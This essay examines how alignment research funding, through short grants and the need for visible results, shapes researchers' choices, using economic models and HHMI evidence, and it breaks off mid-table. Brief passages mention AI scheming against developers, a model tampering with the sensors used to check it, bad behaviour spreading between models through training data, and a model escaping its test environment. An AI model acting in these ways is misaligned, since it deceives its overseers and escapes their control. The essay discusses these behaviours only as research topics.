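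Wentworth explained recruitment less convincingly than selection. He blamed university clubs for filling the field with ordinary science undergraduates, but only about 20% of participants in four recent MATS programmes were undergraduates, and about half of the people accepted were already working.

The best direct evidence of the pressure to show results came from people who had felt it. One junior researcher had stopped chasing papers six months earlier and was much happier. They thought most beginners chased papers for too long, and would have stopped sooner themselves without short grants that required visible progress. They still thought one good paper was worth having because it makes later applications easier. A few accounts like this show that the pressure exists but not how common it is.

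### Evidence since the postmortem

Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that AI safety research has concentrated in a few areas instead of diversifying. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks produce their outputs. The article quotes a 2024 paper in which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wryly explained why academics had joined the field: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

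This fits the claim that money and the company of other researchers draw people to the same topics. It fits poorly with the claim that popular topics are easy and useless, since Wentworth thought interpretability could plausibly reach the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long. Popular topics can also lose support, as when Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work around the time of the article.

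The article describes a similar pressure inside companies. A former OpenAI employee recalled that communications, legal and policy staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. These researchers had salaries and no grants to renew, but they still chose questions partly by what they could show.

*What just happened?*, a more recent post by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, looks back at how alignment researchers helped speed up AI development. It argues that the future could go in so many ways that people can find a reason why almost any research is valuable, and that outside incentives then decide which reasons they believe. One example is WebGPT, a system that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who worked on it, suggested it might make models more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment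 joined the project. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

The post supports Wentworth's view that the justification often comes after the choice, but the incentives it describes are mostly money, prestige and closeness to power at AI companies. It does not show that grant renewals have the same effect. Work that advances a company's products is also a different problem from work that is merely easy.

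The two main explanations for why so many people do tractable work are selection and a well-founded belief that such work is best. Either would produce this pattern, so none of this evidence can distinguish between them. Comparing what similar researchers choose on short and long grants would do so much better than another count of who works on what.

### What legible results are good for

The need for visible results also protects researchers from their own errors in reasoning. People are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning when they can't check them against evidence, and a theory of ideal agents may go for years without an experiment that could refute it. The argument in *What just happened?* also applies here. If it is easy to invent reasons why an experiment matters, it must be at least as easy to invent them for a theory that nobody can test.

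Small communities can share a mistake, too. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with the ape-language research of the 1970s. The paper takes the risk of scheming seriously but warns that a close-knit group of researchers who already expect misbehaviour may read too much into their evidence. The obvious defence is to produce results that outsiders can check.

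Formal peer review is often a poor way to do that checking. Conferences take at least three months, which is a long time in AI, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Researchers can make their work legible without a journal, and they may get better feedback by sharing code that others can run or by making a clear prediction with a date.

Visible work also helps people without connections. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it was much easier to pick someone the team already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". If funders stopped looking at outputs, they would have to rely more on personal trust, and an outsider in a country with no alignment community would probably lose most. Anthropic and OpenAI both value research ability over credentials, and finished work is one of the few ways a stranger can demonstrate that ability.

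Finally, requiring outputs makes it harder to take the money and do nothing. If a funder doesn't ask for evidence of work, some people will apply with no intention of doing any.

Work that suits a short fellowship can also be surprising and useful. Anthropic's fellows studied subliminal learning, in which a model that "loves owls" writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the same preference. Bad behaviour can spread the same way, even after researchers filter the data carefully. Another fellow's method for quickly blocking new ways around a model's safeguards became a key part of Anthropic's protections.

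### Whether funders have fairly tested unproven newcomers

If good early work is hard to recognise, a funder could back many promising people and ask for little in return. Some people in the field want grantmakers to do this because they think thousands of talented young researchers have decent ideas but no way to prove it.

A sceptic who had benefited from early-career support replied that funders had already tried this many times without changing the field. The Long-Term Future Fund had paid for people to learn new skills or change careers, and many MATS graduates had received grants to continue their research. The sceptic compared the funder's choice to a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of pulls between slot machines with unknown odds. After many pulls without a jackpot, the gambler should try other machines more often. The sceptic also said that more opportunists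 were applying than before, and wanted to raise the bar for such grants but not end them. The sceptic had no figures on how many people had received them.

Defenders of the idea answered that these grants had never tested it, because most were short and required applicants to present an agenda. A fair trial, they argued, would fund people for at least two years, require few outputs, and renew support according to how their thinking was developing. An experienced alignment researcher would judge this by talking with them occasionally for a year or so. The trial would also give as much credit for showing that a whole class of ideas cannot work as for proposing a new one. One suggestion was to let each established researcher choose five people to support for two years, with no questions asked.

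The sceptic agreed that this would be a great programme and that it differed from what funders had tried, but the two sides still disagreed about how newcomers should prepare. The sceptic had spent too long looking for original ideas without understanding what makes alignment hard, and wanted newcomers to begin with earlier theoretical work. The other side thought most people who studied that work missed its deeper lessons, and that it was more useful to keep asking why a question matters.

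The rarer breakthroughs are expected to be, the less a funder can learn from earlier grants that produced none. Suppose 100 newcomers received grants and none made a breakthrough. If each had a 5% chance, this would happen less than 1% of the time, so a funder could be fairly sure the odds were lower. If each had a 1% chance, it would happen 37% of the time, so the funder couldn't rule that out. At $50,000 a grant, even a 1% chance would mean one breakthrough per $5 million on average, which many funders would consider a bargain.

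If a breakthrough usually takes two years, 100 six-month grants would fail however good the people were, so the defenders are right that the record is weak evidence about longer support. But they could make the same excuse after a two-year trial, so they should say beforehand how many people they would fund and what result would change their minds.

### Signs worth checking

A researcher or funder can compare documents they already have to look for signs that the need for visible results is changing the research. None of these signs is conclusive, because most can appear for good reasons as well as bad ones.

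| What to look at | Reason for concern | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The main question in the proposal, the progress report and the renewal application | It shrinks before each renewal | The researcher can name the finding that ruled out the larger version |
| New assumptions | One of them removes the difficulty that made the problem matter | There is a plan for dropping it later |
| Ideas the researcher turned down | Most would have taken too long | Quick tests of them went badly |
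| What the researcher would do with three years of assured funding | Something unrelated to the current project | The current project tests an idea or builds a skill that the larger one needs |

The last question is probably the most revealing, but only if the researcher can answer honestly, so someone who has no say in the grant's renewal should ask it. Researchers working alone can write down their answer at the start of a grant and reread it before applying for the next one.

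Funders can also check their own renewal decisions. If every grantee they renewed in the past two years had produced a paper, applicants will assume they need one, even if the funders publicly promise to tolerate failure.

Research can also change too little. If the question has not changed in two years and nobody outside the project can name anything the researcher has ruled out, the researcher may need more contact with critics or experiments, and more patience from the funder is unlikely to help.

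### A two-year question in ten weeks

Suppose a researcher wants to spend two years on Carol's problem, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when it may have tampered with every sensor anyone could use to check. They would spend the first year working out what a solution would have to look like, and perhaps whether one is possible. The only support available is a ten-week fellowship in which fellows are expected to produce a paper.

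The obvious project is to build a simulated room with a valuable object and several cameras. A small AI model learns to predict what the cameras will show, and in some runs an intruder steals the object and feeds the cameras a false picture. The researcher labels these runs and trains a detector to recognise them from the model's internal activity. Building the simulation takes three weeks, the experiments take five, and writing takes the last two. If the detector catches 90% of the thefts in new runs, the researcher has a clear result and a good chart.

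This has several advantages. The researcher ends up with working code and practical experience that an employer will recognise. Other people can criticise the method or reuse the simulation. The experiment may also show by week five that the model doesn't represent the theft in any form the detector can find, which the researcher might not have guessed from theory alone.

The project leaves out what made the original question difficult. The researcher could label the thefts only because the simulation kept a true record of what happened, and the original question concerns cases where nobody has such a record. A detector trained with correct labels might fail completely when the tampering is too clever for anyone to label. The paper could list this as a limitation and still lead to another ten-week project with better labels, then another with a larger model. After two years the researcher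 would have several papers but would not have started on the original question.

A better version of the experiment keeps the hard part of the problem and shrinks everything else. The researcher trains the detector only on thefts that a person watching the cameras could have spotted, then tests it on thefts that would have fooled that person, using the simulation's true record only to score the test. This version is more likely to fail and will probably produce a less impressive chart, but either result would affect the two-year plan. Success would suggest that training on labels from easy cases can carry over to some hard ones, and failure would give the researcher a specific gap to explain.

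The ten weeks would still take time from the larger question, about a tenth of a two-year grant or almost a fifth of a one-year grant, not counting the time spent on applications. A researcher who can get only ten-week placements has no time left for that question, however well they design each project.

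## Why funders find it hard to forgive failure without rewarding idleness

A longer grant would give a researcher time for a question that takes two years to answer. But during those two years, the funder may struggle to tell a researcher whose idea is failing from one who has stopped working. Economists call this a hidden-action problem because the people who hand out rewards see the result of the work but not the effort or risk behind it.

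Failure is weaker evidence of idleness when the project was hard. Suppose one grantee in ten does no work. If the other nine choose projects that succeed 90% of the time, a grantee with nothing to show has a 53% chance of having been idle. If they choose projects that succeed 30% of the time, the chance is 14%. A funder should therefore think better of someone who fails at something difficult, provided the funder knows how difficult it was. But idle researchers have a strong incentive to say that their projects were extremely ambitious.

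### A model of effort and risk

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, ask what reward system scientists would choose for themselves under these conditions. In their model, each researcher carries out one study and privately chooses its scientific risk r and their own effort e, both between 0 and 1. Scientific risk is the chance that the study yields nothing publishable even with full effort. Effort places a burden c(e) on the researcher, which rises faster the harder they work. Risk doesn't add to this burden.

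The study produces a result of scientific value v, which is zero if the result is unpublishable. More risk makes a zero more likely but raises the average value of publishable results. More effort improves the odds of reaching any given value, and no effort guarantees a zero.

The scientific community sees only v and pays a reward w(v), which stands for money, jobs and prestige together. Researchers are risk-averse about rewards, so each extra unit adds less to their utility u. A researcher's payoff is the average utility of the reward minus the cost of effort:

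payoff = E[u(w(v))] − c(e)

The community looks for the reward rule that gives its members the highest payoff, subject to three constraints. A more valuable result can never earn less than a less valuable one. Total rewards cannot exceed what the public provides, which depends on how productive science is overall. Finally, the community cannot order anyone to work hard or take risks, so the rule has to make the intended effort and risk the researcher's own best choice.

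Forgiving failure risks rewarding idleness because the community can't see how much effort researchers make. If it could, it would pay everyone who did the agreed work the same amount, whatever the result. Researchers would then take as much risk as was best for science at that level of effort, even if the community couldn't see the risk, because someone with a guaranteed wage loses nothing by choosing the project with the highest expected value.

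When a research community can't observe effort, equal pay gives researchers no financial reason to work. The community therefore has to pay more to those who publish, which penalises anyone whose risky project fails. A lack of results is some evidence that a researcher took risks, which the community wants to encourage, and some evidence that they were idle, which it does not. The community could encourage risk-taking again by paying far more for major discoveries, but researchers' livelihoods would then depend heavily on luck. Researchers who set their own rules prefer smaller differences in pay and accept that this makes their science more cautious.

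Gross and Bergstrom prove that researchers take less risk than is best for science when effort affects only the chance of publishing. In the more realistic case, where effort also improves the quality of what gets published, they give a numerical example and have found no counterexample, but they have no proof. In their simpler example, the average scientific value per researcher is e × r × (1 − r), where e is effort and r is risk. Science advances fastest, at 0.25, with full effort and a 50% chance of failure. The rule that researchers prefer gives about 0.203, or 19% less.

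A planner who cared mainly about progress could get the full 0.25 by concentrating rewards on the biggest discoveries, though researchers would be worse off. A foundation is closer to this planner than the scientific community is, because it sets its own terms. But it cannot make people accept those terms, and it still needs researchers to tell it which discoveries matter. Its grantees also return to a job market whose rules it does not set.

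### What it costs to pay for failure

In a simple example, a safe project yields a result worth 1 with probability 0.9, and a risky project yields a result worth 5 with probability 0.3. Neither yields anything if the researcher makes no effort. The risky project is worth more on average, at 1.5 against 0.9. But if the reward equals the value of the result and the researcher's utility is the square root of the reward, the safe project gives an average utility of 0.90 and the risky one 0.67 (0.3 × √5), so the researcher chooses the safe one.

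The funder could pay a sum f for any failure. The two projects become equally attractive when 0.90 + 0.1√f = 0.67 + 0.7√f, which makes f about 0.146. A slightly larger payment would make the risky project more attractive. But someone who does nothing also fails, and so collects the payment. This reduces the gain in utility from working, before subtracting the burden of effort, from 0.90 to 0.56. If effort lowers the researcher's utility by 0.6, they would have worked without the payment but will now stay idle.

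The funder has other ways to remove the bias towards safety:

| Reward rule | Utility from safe project | Utility from risky project | Utility from no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equals value | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The same, plus 0.146 for any failure | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Reward for the small success cut to 0.556 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Flat 1.5 for work on the risky project, if the funder can see it | 0 | 1.22 | 0 |

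Cutting the reward for small successes leaves the researcher with a stronger reason to work than paying for failure does, but it also leaves them much worse off. This is a small version of the planner's solution. Paying directly for the work is clearly best if the funder can do it, because the researcher gets a guaranteed 1.5 and the funder spends no more on average than it would by rewarding results on the risky project.

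A monthly stipend that arrives whatever the results already pays for failure, so the incentive to work comes from what follows the grant, such as a renewal, a job or a better reputation. Phase-down funding, meaning reduced or time-limited support after a grant is not renewed, adds to the payment for failure. A few months of it should do little harm to motivation if success is worth much more to the researcher, but a guarantee of permanent support could do a lot of harm.

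### Different researchers and several projects

Gross and Bergstrom assume that all researchers are alike and that each attempts a single study. But researchers differ in ability, taste for risk and how much they care about the result, and at first only they know these things about themselves. Generous terms for failure may attract people who plan to do very little, while a funder who pays only for breakthroughs may attract people with enough savings not to mind failing. People who give up well-paid jobs for a smaller stipend have probably shown some commitment already, so a funder can be more lenient with them.

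*Rewarding failure* (2024) models someone who can shirk and who knows more than the funder about the project's prospects. The funder has to reward success to discourage shirking, but even with this gap in knowledge, the best contract can reward failure as well.

Allowing more than one project helps considerably. Suppose the researcher in the example can divide their time equally between the safe project and the risky one, and each then yields half as much when it succeeds. The average utility is 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the safe project alone, so the researcher takes on some risk without any payment for failure. The average value of the work rises from 0.9 to 1.2. The finished safe project also shows the funder that the researcher has been working, which makes failure on the risky one easier to forgive. This only works if the risky agenda can progress at half speed, and some probably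 cannot.

Many programmes for risky research also ask applicants what their last grant produced. Gross and Bergstrom see this as a mixed message, but possibly a reasonable compromise for funders who can verify only outputs.

### Trying a new method before an old one

An early failure has some value if the researcher can act on it. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a worker who, in each of two periods, can shirk, use a known method or try a new one. The funder sees only whether each period ends in success or failure.

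Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being good. If it is good, it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds 5% of the time. The first attempt with the new method therefore has a 39% chance of success, which is worse than the known method. But if that attempt succeeds, the chance that the method is good rises to 92%, and a second attempt has an 83% chance of success.

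The sensible way to explore is to try the new method first, keep it if it succeeds and return to the known method if it fails. This gives 0.39 + (0.39 × 0.83) + (0.61 × 0.5) = 1.02 expected successes, compared with 1.00 from using the known method twice. If a first failure ends the funding, the new method gives 0.72 expected successes and the known method 0.75, so the researcher should choose the known method even though neither method's chance of success has changed.

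A longer funding horizon makes exploration more attractive. Over ten periods, a researcher who tried the new method once and then stayed with whichever method looked better would expect about 6.1 successes, compared with five from using only the known method.

Manso then calculates the cheapest payments that would persuade a self-interested worker to explore. The funder pays nothing extra for an early success, because the known method is the easiest way to get one. It pays for a success that follows a failure, to keep the worker trying, and for two successes in a row. As a result, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

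Whether the funder should also pay for early failure depends on which outcome is the best evidence that a researcher explored rather than played safe. In the example, an early failure is 1.22 times as likely with the new method as with the known one, and two successes in a row are 1.30 times as likely. Two successes are the better evidence, so a large late reward is the cheaper way to encourage exploration. If only three in ten new methods were good, the ratios would be 1.39 and 0.98, and paying for early failure would be cheaper, though exploring would then need more than two periods to be worthwhile. An unconventional alignment agenda with a 10% chance of success looks much more like this second case. Even then, the funder must also reward later success, or some people will fail on purpose.

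The model suggests that funders should tolerate early failure and save the largest rewards for later. They should also commit in advance, because they will be tempted to spend the money elsewhere once a project has failed. Manso shows that a series of short contracts makes it more expensive, and sometimes impossible, to encourage exploration. Researchers also need feedback. Without it, they cannot know whether to switch methods, and the best plan that starts with the new method yields only 0.89 successes.

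The threat of ending support discourages shirking, but it also pushes researchers towards the known method. A funder who worries mainly about idleness should therefore be quicker to stop a grant than one who worries mainly about excessive caution.

Saying that failure is tolerated is not enough if people doubt it. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches with a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year, and the team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept too many failures. Musser reports a similar case at the European Research Council, which boasted that 80% of the projects in a programme for high-risk research had produced major advances. Bergstrom thought the council had missed the irony of boasting about a high success rate in high-risk research.

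In a laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso, people playing a game about running a lemonade stand explored more when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of this group ended with the best location, compared with 60% on a fixed wage and 40% on ordinary pay for performance. This is good evidence that rewards affect exploration. It is weaker evidence about idleness, because a short game offers far less temptation to idle than two unsupervised years. Research on biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute is closer to the funder's problem.

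### When effort is not in doubt

The case for protecting people after failure is stronger if the funder already knows that they work hard. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models specialists who decide whether to recommend a risky project and worry about their reputation if it fails. In this model, which has no hidden effort, the cheapest way to encourage more risk is to pay after failures and offer no bonus for success.

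The reason is that a bonus for success goes mostly to confident people who would have gone ahead anyway. Suppose the people who propose risky projects are 50% confident of success on average, while an undecided person is 30% confident. A $1,000 bonus for success costs the funder $500 per project on average but is worth only $300 in expectation to the undecided person. A $1,000 payment for failure also costs $500 on average but is worth $700 to them.

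A promise of continued employment or a period without evaluation would give the same protection as cash. Lukyanov and colleagues also find that the funder should never remove all the excess caution, because the last few projects it would gain are barely worth having.

Even a hard-working researcher's failure is difficult to interpret, because it may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, shows that someone who can't tell which is true should sometimes return to approaches they have abandoned. Suppose each approach has an even chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds within the grant 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard. After one failure, the chance that the approach was sound falls from 50% to 33%. If a second approach also fails,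 the chance that the first was sound rises slightly, to 36%, because the problem now looks harder. A funder who drops an agenda after one failed grant may therefore want to reconsider it if rival agendas also fail.

Wu's model also complicates the rule about late rewards. In it, the researcher is willing to work but stays too long with each approach. To encourage more attempts, the funder should offer a larger share of early successes, since an approach tried early remains available later. But as failures accumulate and both sides become pessimistic, the funder may have to raise the share to keep the search going. The best share can fall and then rise over time, depending on which effect is stronger.

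Funders should still penalise some failures. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) adds a hidden choice between a safe way of working and a faster one that is more likely to end in a breakdown, such as a clinical trial that stops because patients come to harm. Paying for progress makes the faster way tempting, so the funder has to penalise breakdowns, and the penalty has to be harsher when the funder asks for more effort. An alignment funder could reasonably promise not to punish a null result while still penalising someone who skipped precautions and so let a dangerous model escape its test environment.

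### Watching the work

The scientific community is too large and scattered to monitor how individual researchers work, but a small alignment funder can monitor its fellows. An experienced researcher could meet each of ten fellows for two hours every fortnight, reading their notes and discussing what has changed, in about a quarter of a full-time job. That should be enough to tell whether a fellow is working, though perhaps not whether they are working well.

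Researchers may dislike supervision. Bergstrom told Musser that he didn't want anybody "looking over my shoulder and counting face time". A regular conversation about ideas is less intrusive than a record of hours and probably harder to fake. It also provides the feedback that exploration needs. Manso finds that a funder who can observe the work only imperfectly should pay partly for what it observes and partly for results, giving more weight to observation as it becomes more accurate.

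Few people are qualified to judge whether someone pursuing an unconventional agenda is working seriously, just as few are qualified to review the research, and the best judge may be a friend or collaborator of the researcher. An outsider might be impressed by someone who talks well and does little.

Small funders are also badly placed to absorb failures. A funder that makes five of the 10% bets described earlier has a 59% chance of no successes, and its own donors may lose patience. A larger funder has too many grantees to know each one, but it could pay other people to monitor them, perhaps by funding small programmes and promising not to judge those programmes on a single cohort.

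A funder who observes a researcher's work closely can protect their pay more easily than their reputation, because future employers did not see the work. Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, suggests that making failures visible could help. In his model, researchers with good reputations become more willing to take risks when a failed project stays on the record and counts as work. His main example is Registered Reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study based on its design, before anyone knows the result. He proposes ways to test the model's prediction but has no data yet.

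Gross and Bergstrom also think Registered Reports could reduce the career risk of a null result, but they point out that researchers must first persuade their peers to approve the design. This requirement may count against someone whose private beliefs differ from the mainstream. They expect the format to suit clinical trials and replications better than mathematical or theoretical work. Both limits apply to many unconventional alignment agendas. A funder that has watched the work can at least write a detailed reference, and criteria for judging a failed project would make that reference more credible.

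The rule about commitment is also difficult for a small funder to follow. A promise to support someone through an early failure is worth little if the fund might close, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. Paying the whole grant at the start, or giving the money to another organisation to hold, would make the promise more believable. It would also make it harder to stop work that had become harmful, so the agreement should specify when the funder can stop the work.

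### When success is hard to recognise

Funders can reward late success only if someone can recognize it. That is hard in alignment, where a method may fail on later models and a theory may look profound for years before someone finds the mistake.

Poor feedback makes exploration less worthwhile. Suppose the researcher choosing between two methods gets a single, possibly wrong, report on the first attempt and then has to commit to a method. For the new method to be worth trying, the report must be right about 95% of the time if the work lasts two periods, but only 68% if it lasts ten. A long horizon can therefore make up for some bad judgement, because the researcher benefits from a correct report for longer.

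Large rewards for apparent breakthroughs can go to the wrong people. Suppose five of 100 projects are real breakthroughs. If reviewers recognise three of them and mistake a tenth of the other 95 for breakthroughs, only about a quarter of the projects they reward are real breakthroughs. A funder could wait to pay until other researchers have tried to use or break the result, but not for long if transformative AI is only a few years away.

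*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in companies that pay engineers for product changes that pass a noisy experiment. Some worthless changes pass by luck, so a bonus for passing can encourage engineers to test ideas they know are weak. Paying engineers a share of a change's long-run value does not fully solve this, because the company can recover only a limited amount from an engineer whose change does harm. Alignment funders face a similar limit, since they can rarely recover money from a researcher whose celebrated result turns out to be wrong.

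In Liu and colleagues' model, a simple bonus for passing the test is the best contract when both sides expect a change to be worth nothing unless the engineer's private hopes for it prove right. The bonus has to be small enough that an engineer who expects little from the change would not bother to test it. This works only because testing takes effort. Similarly, a prize for alignment research should attract fewer weak entries if a serious entry takes months of work.

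*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that automation lets researchers adapt more quickly to whatever evaluators reward. It argues that exploratory work is especially vulnerable because its importance can take a long time to establish, and cites an experiment in which reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Musser describes an analysis by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers, in which authors who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, while AI tools favoured established topics over new ideas.

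The argument assumes that someone who does no work produces nothing. That assumption is weaker if an idle researcher can generate a passable paper in a weekend. Paying more for papers then still discourages risk but no longer does much to discourage idleness, so funders lose less by no longer requiring early papers and gain more from talking regularly to the researcher.

### Whether competition favours risk anyway

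A field could end up with plenty of risk-takers even if caution is the better choice for each individual. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019), laboratories differ in strategy without anyone choosing one, and the most successful laboratories train the people who start new ones.

O'Connor simulates 100 laboratories, about half of them conservative. A conservative laboratory succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit for each success. A risky laboratory succeeds less often but earns more when it does. Success rates vary between risky laboratories, and at least a quarter of them never succeed. In each round, one of the older laboratories closes, and a student from a laboratory with a lot of accumulated credit opens a new one.

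Risky science did better than its average results would suggest. When a risky success earned ten units, risky laboratories averaged 0.5 units of credit per round against 0.8 for conservative ones, yet the two types took over equally often. A few risky laboratories did so well that they produced a large share of the next generation. Stiffer competition helped risky laboratories further, because it left room only for students from the most successful laboratories.

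The advantage depends partly on whether success can be taught. When a risky success earned seven units, conservative laboratories usually won if risk-takers' students started with a new success rate. Risk-taking became more common as students became more likely to inherit their adviser's rate. This is discouraging for some unconventional agendas, because a fellow can learn to run a mentor's experiments in a few months but may not be able to learn how the mentor finds productive theoretical questions.

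O'Connor presents the simulation as showing what could happen, without claiming that real science works this way. Even if it does, a field that gets its risk-takers this way does so to the detriment of the many researchers whose laboratories leave no successors. Selection also takes several academic generations, and alignment may not have that much time.

Risky laboratories in the model also have a protection that most alignment researchers lack, since laboratories in the simulation close because of age and never because of failure. A risky laboratory can go many rounds without a success and still be open when its idea works, whereas an independent researcher with nothing to show may have to leave when the first grant runs out.

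## What long, failure-tolerant funding has done in other fields

Some American biologists have a milder form of the protection given to laboratories in O'Connor's simulation. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, appoints scientists for several years at a time, reviews them leniently at first and gives them time to find other funding if it doesn't renew their appointments. Most of their colleagues rely on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research, whose grants are shorter and harder to renew without results. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists under the two systems. HHMI's terms closely match what Manso's theory recommends, so the comparison also tests the theory.

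### Two ways to fund a biologist

When the scientists in the study joined HHMI in the 1990s, an HHMI appointment differed in several ways from an R01, the NIH's most common grant for projects that scientists propose.

| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Typically three to five years | Usually five years, and typically renewed at least once |
| What the money is for | A project with set deliverables | A person, who may change direction |
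| First review | Like any other | Lenient |
| If the funder does not renew | Money stops | Two years of phase-down funding |
| Time taken by a review | At least three months | Six weeks |
| Feedback | Some, at renewal | Detailed, from leading scientists, plus annual meetings |

HHMI asked investigators to submit only five papers and a short plan when they sought renewal. The average investigator published 29 papers in the first five years, so investigators had little to gain from publishing more papers just to lengthen their list.

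HHMI was more lenient at the first review than at the second, ending 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28.3% of the remainder after the second. About two in five investigators had lost their appointments by the end of the second term. An investigator's publications had no detectable effect on the first decision. At the second, each extra paper among the most-cited 1% raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points, roughly twice the effect of an ordinary paper. But an investigator dropped after a five-year first term still received seven years of support in total, while none of the five alignment fellowships compared earlier guarantees even six months.

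In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on earlier work and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway and had strong results within four years. The reviewers of his renewal application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. By his own account, his funding would have ended abruptly if the data had come too late. His case doesn't show how often such risks succeed, because scientists who took them and lost their grants are less likely to have their stories published.

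### Finding a fair comparison

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were one-off awards worth about a third of a typical R01, so the winners still needed NIH grants to keep their laboratories going.

Before their appointments, the HHMI investigators had published an average of 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1%, against 3.7 for the prize winners. To adjust for this gap, Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's record and background to estimate how likely HHMI would have been to appoint them, then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators. They left out four investigators whose records were too strong to match and 45 prize winners whose records were too weak.

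Their preferred method, which economists call difference-in-differences, also measures how much each scientist's output changed after the date of appointment and compares that change between the two groups. A permanent difference in talent or temperament cancels out because it affects a scientist's work both before and after that date. But the method cannot remove a difference that would have appeared anyway, for instance if HHMI's judges were good at spotting people about to start a new line of work.

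### More successes and more flops

By this method, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The gain was largest for the most-cited papers, the kind a funder of risky research hopes for.

The size of that last effect is uncertain, since its standard error implies a range from roughly 23% to 215%. Without the weighting, difference-in-differences gives an increase of 44%, while a comparison that doesn't account for how HHMI chose people gives 162%. All of these are increases, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The blog Nintil calls the reported effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true".

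The HHMI investigators' gains also took four or five years to appear. For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate, and the prize winners may even have been slightly ahead on highly cited papers. A funder who evaluated the programme at that point would probably have concluded that it had no effect. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about the delay, and some said they had waited until their first renewal before branching out. Perhaps they did not fully trust HHMI to tolerate failure until they had been through a review.

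HHMI investigators also produced 35% more flops than comparable prize winners did. Azoulay and colleagues define a flop as a paper that did worse, relative to others of the same year, than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The extra flops suggest that the investigators took bigger risks, which should lead to more bad papers as well as more good ones. If HHMI had simply picked rising stars who would have succeeded anyway, the investigators should have had fewer bad papers.

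The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than the 35% figure suggests. That figure comes from comparing the weighted groups with each other, because the data did not allow a before-and-after comparison. By the same method, the investigators published about 25% more papers overall, so the chance that any one paper flopped rose by less than a tenth. Before adjustment, the two groups had almost the same average number of flops, 3.48 and 3.45. A second measure, the number of papers in the bottom quarter by citations, also rose, but the estimate is too imprecise to mean much. Even so, the share of flops did not fall while the share of very highly cited papers rose sharply, and a general improvement in quality would not easily explain both. The pattern favours risk-taking as the explanation, but it is not strong enough to support the whole argument.

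The investigators also changed research topics. The keywords on their later papers overlapped with those on their earlier papers about 10% less than the prize winners' did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. These measures are useful because they don't depend on whether the new work succeeded.

Researchers who hope to return to conventional funding after a period of exploration may find it harder to get. Between 2003 and 2008, HHMI investigators applied for fewer R01 grants than the prize winners and received worse scores from NIH reviewers. Azoulay and colleagues think the scores were worse because NIH reviewers dislike exploratory work, but acknowledge that scientists with HHMI money may also have put less effort into their applications.

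### Money, prestige and secure jobs

HHMI did not choose scientists at random. Universities nominate candidates for a limited number of places, which makes it less likely that adventurous scientists put themselves forward, but the judges could still have favoured adventurous scientists.

HHMI also gave its investigators generous research budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Papers per dollar is a crude measure, because good ideas may be scarce however much money is available, but the result means that a funder with a fixed budget cannot tell from the study whether to give fewer people longer grants.

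Prestige probably explains less. In a later comparison of matched pairs of papers, described in The Scientist, some papers already in print were cited more after their authors joined HHMI. The increase was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals, and younger authors with less established reputations were more likely to benefit. Azoulay and colleagues consider the overall effect very modest. The name of a respected fellowship might matter more for an unknown alignment researcher than it did for these biologists.

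The biggest difference from alignment is who received the money. HHMI chose people who already ran their own laboratories, had usually published at least one major paper and were often close to a tenure decision. They kept their university posts throughout. So few left science that Azoulay and colleagues could not use departures as a measure of failure. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how a failed project affects the career of someone with no post to fall back on.

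### Changing one term at a time

HHMI offered its terms together, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a long appointment from that of a gentle first review or good feedback. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, could vary the terms separately in a 20-round lemonade-stand experiment. Participants began with a recipe and location that worked fairly well, and could either refine these or look for a better combination. The best location needed a very different recipe, so moving there usually meant some bad rounds first.

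Besides the three pay schemes in the previous section, Ederer and Manso tested two that added a threat to end the game after ten rounds if profits were too low. One of these paid compensation to anyone whose game ended early.

| Pay scheme | Choices away from the starting location, first ten rounds | Participants at the best location at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 51% | 40% |
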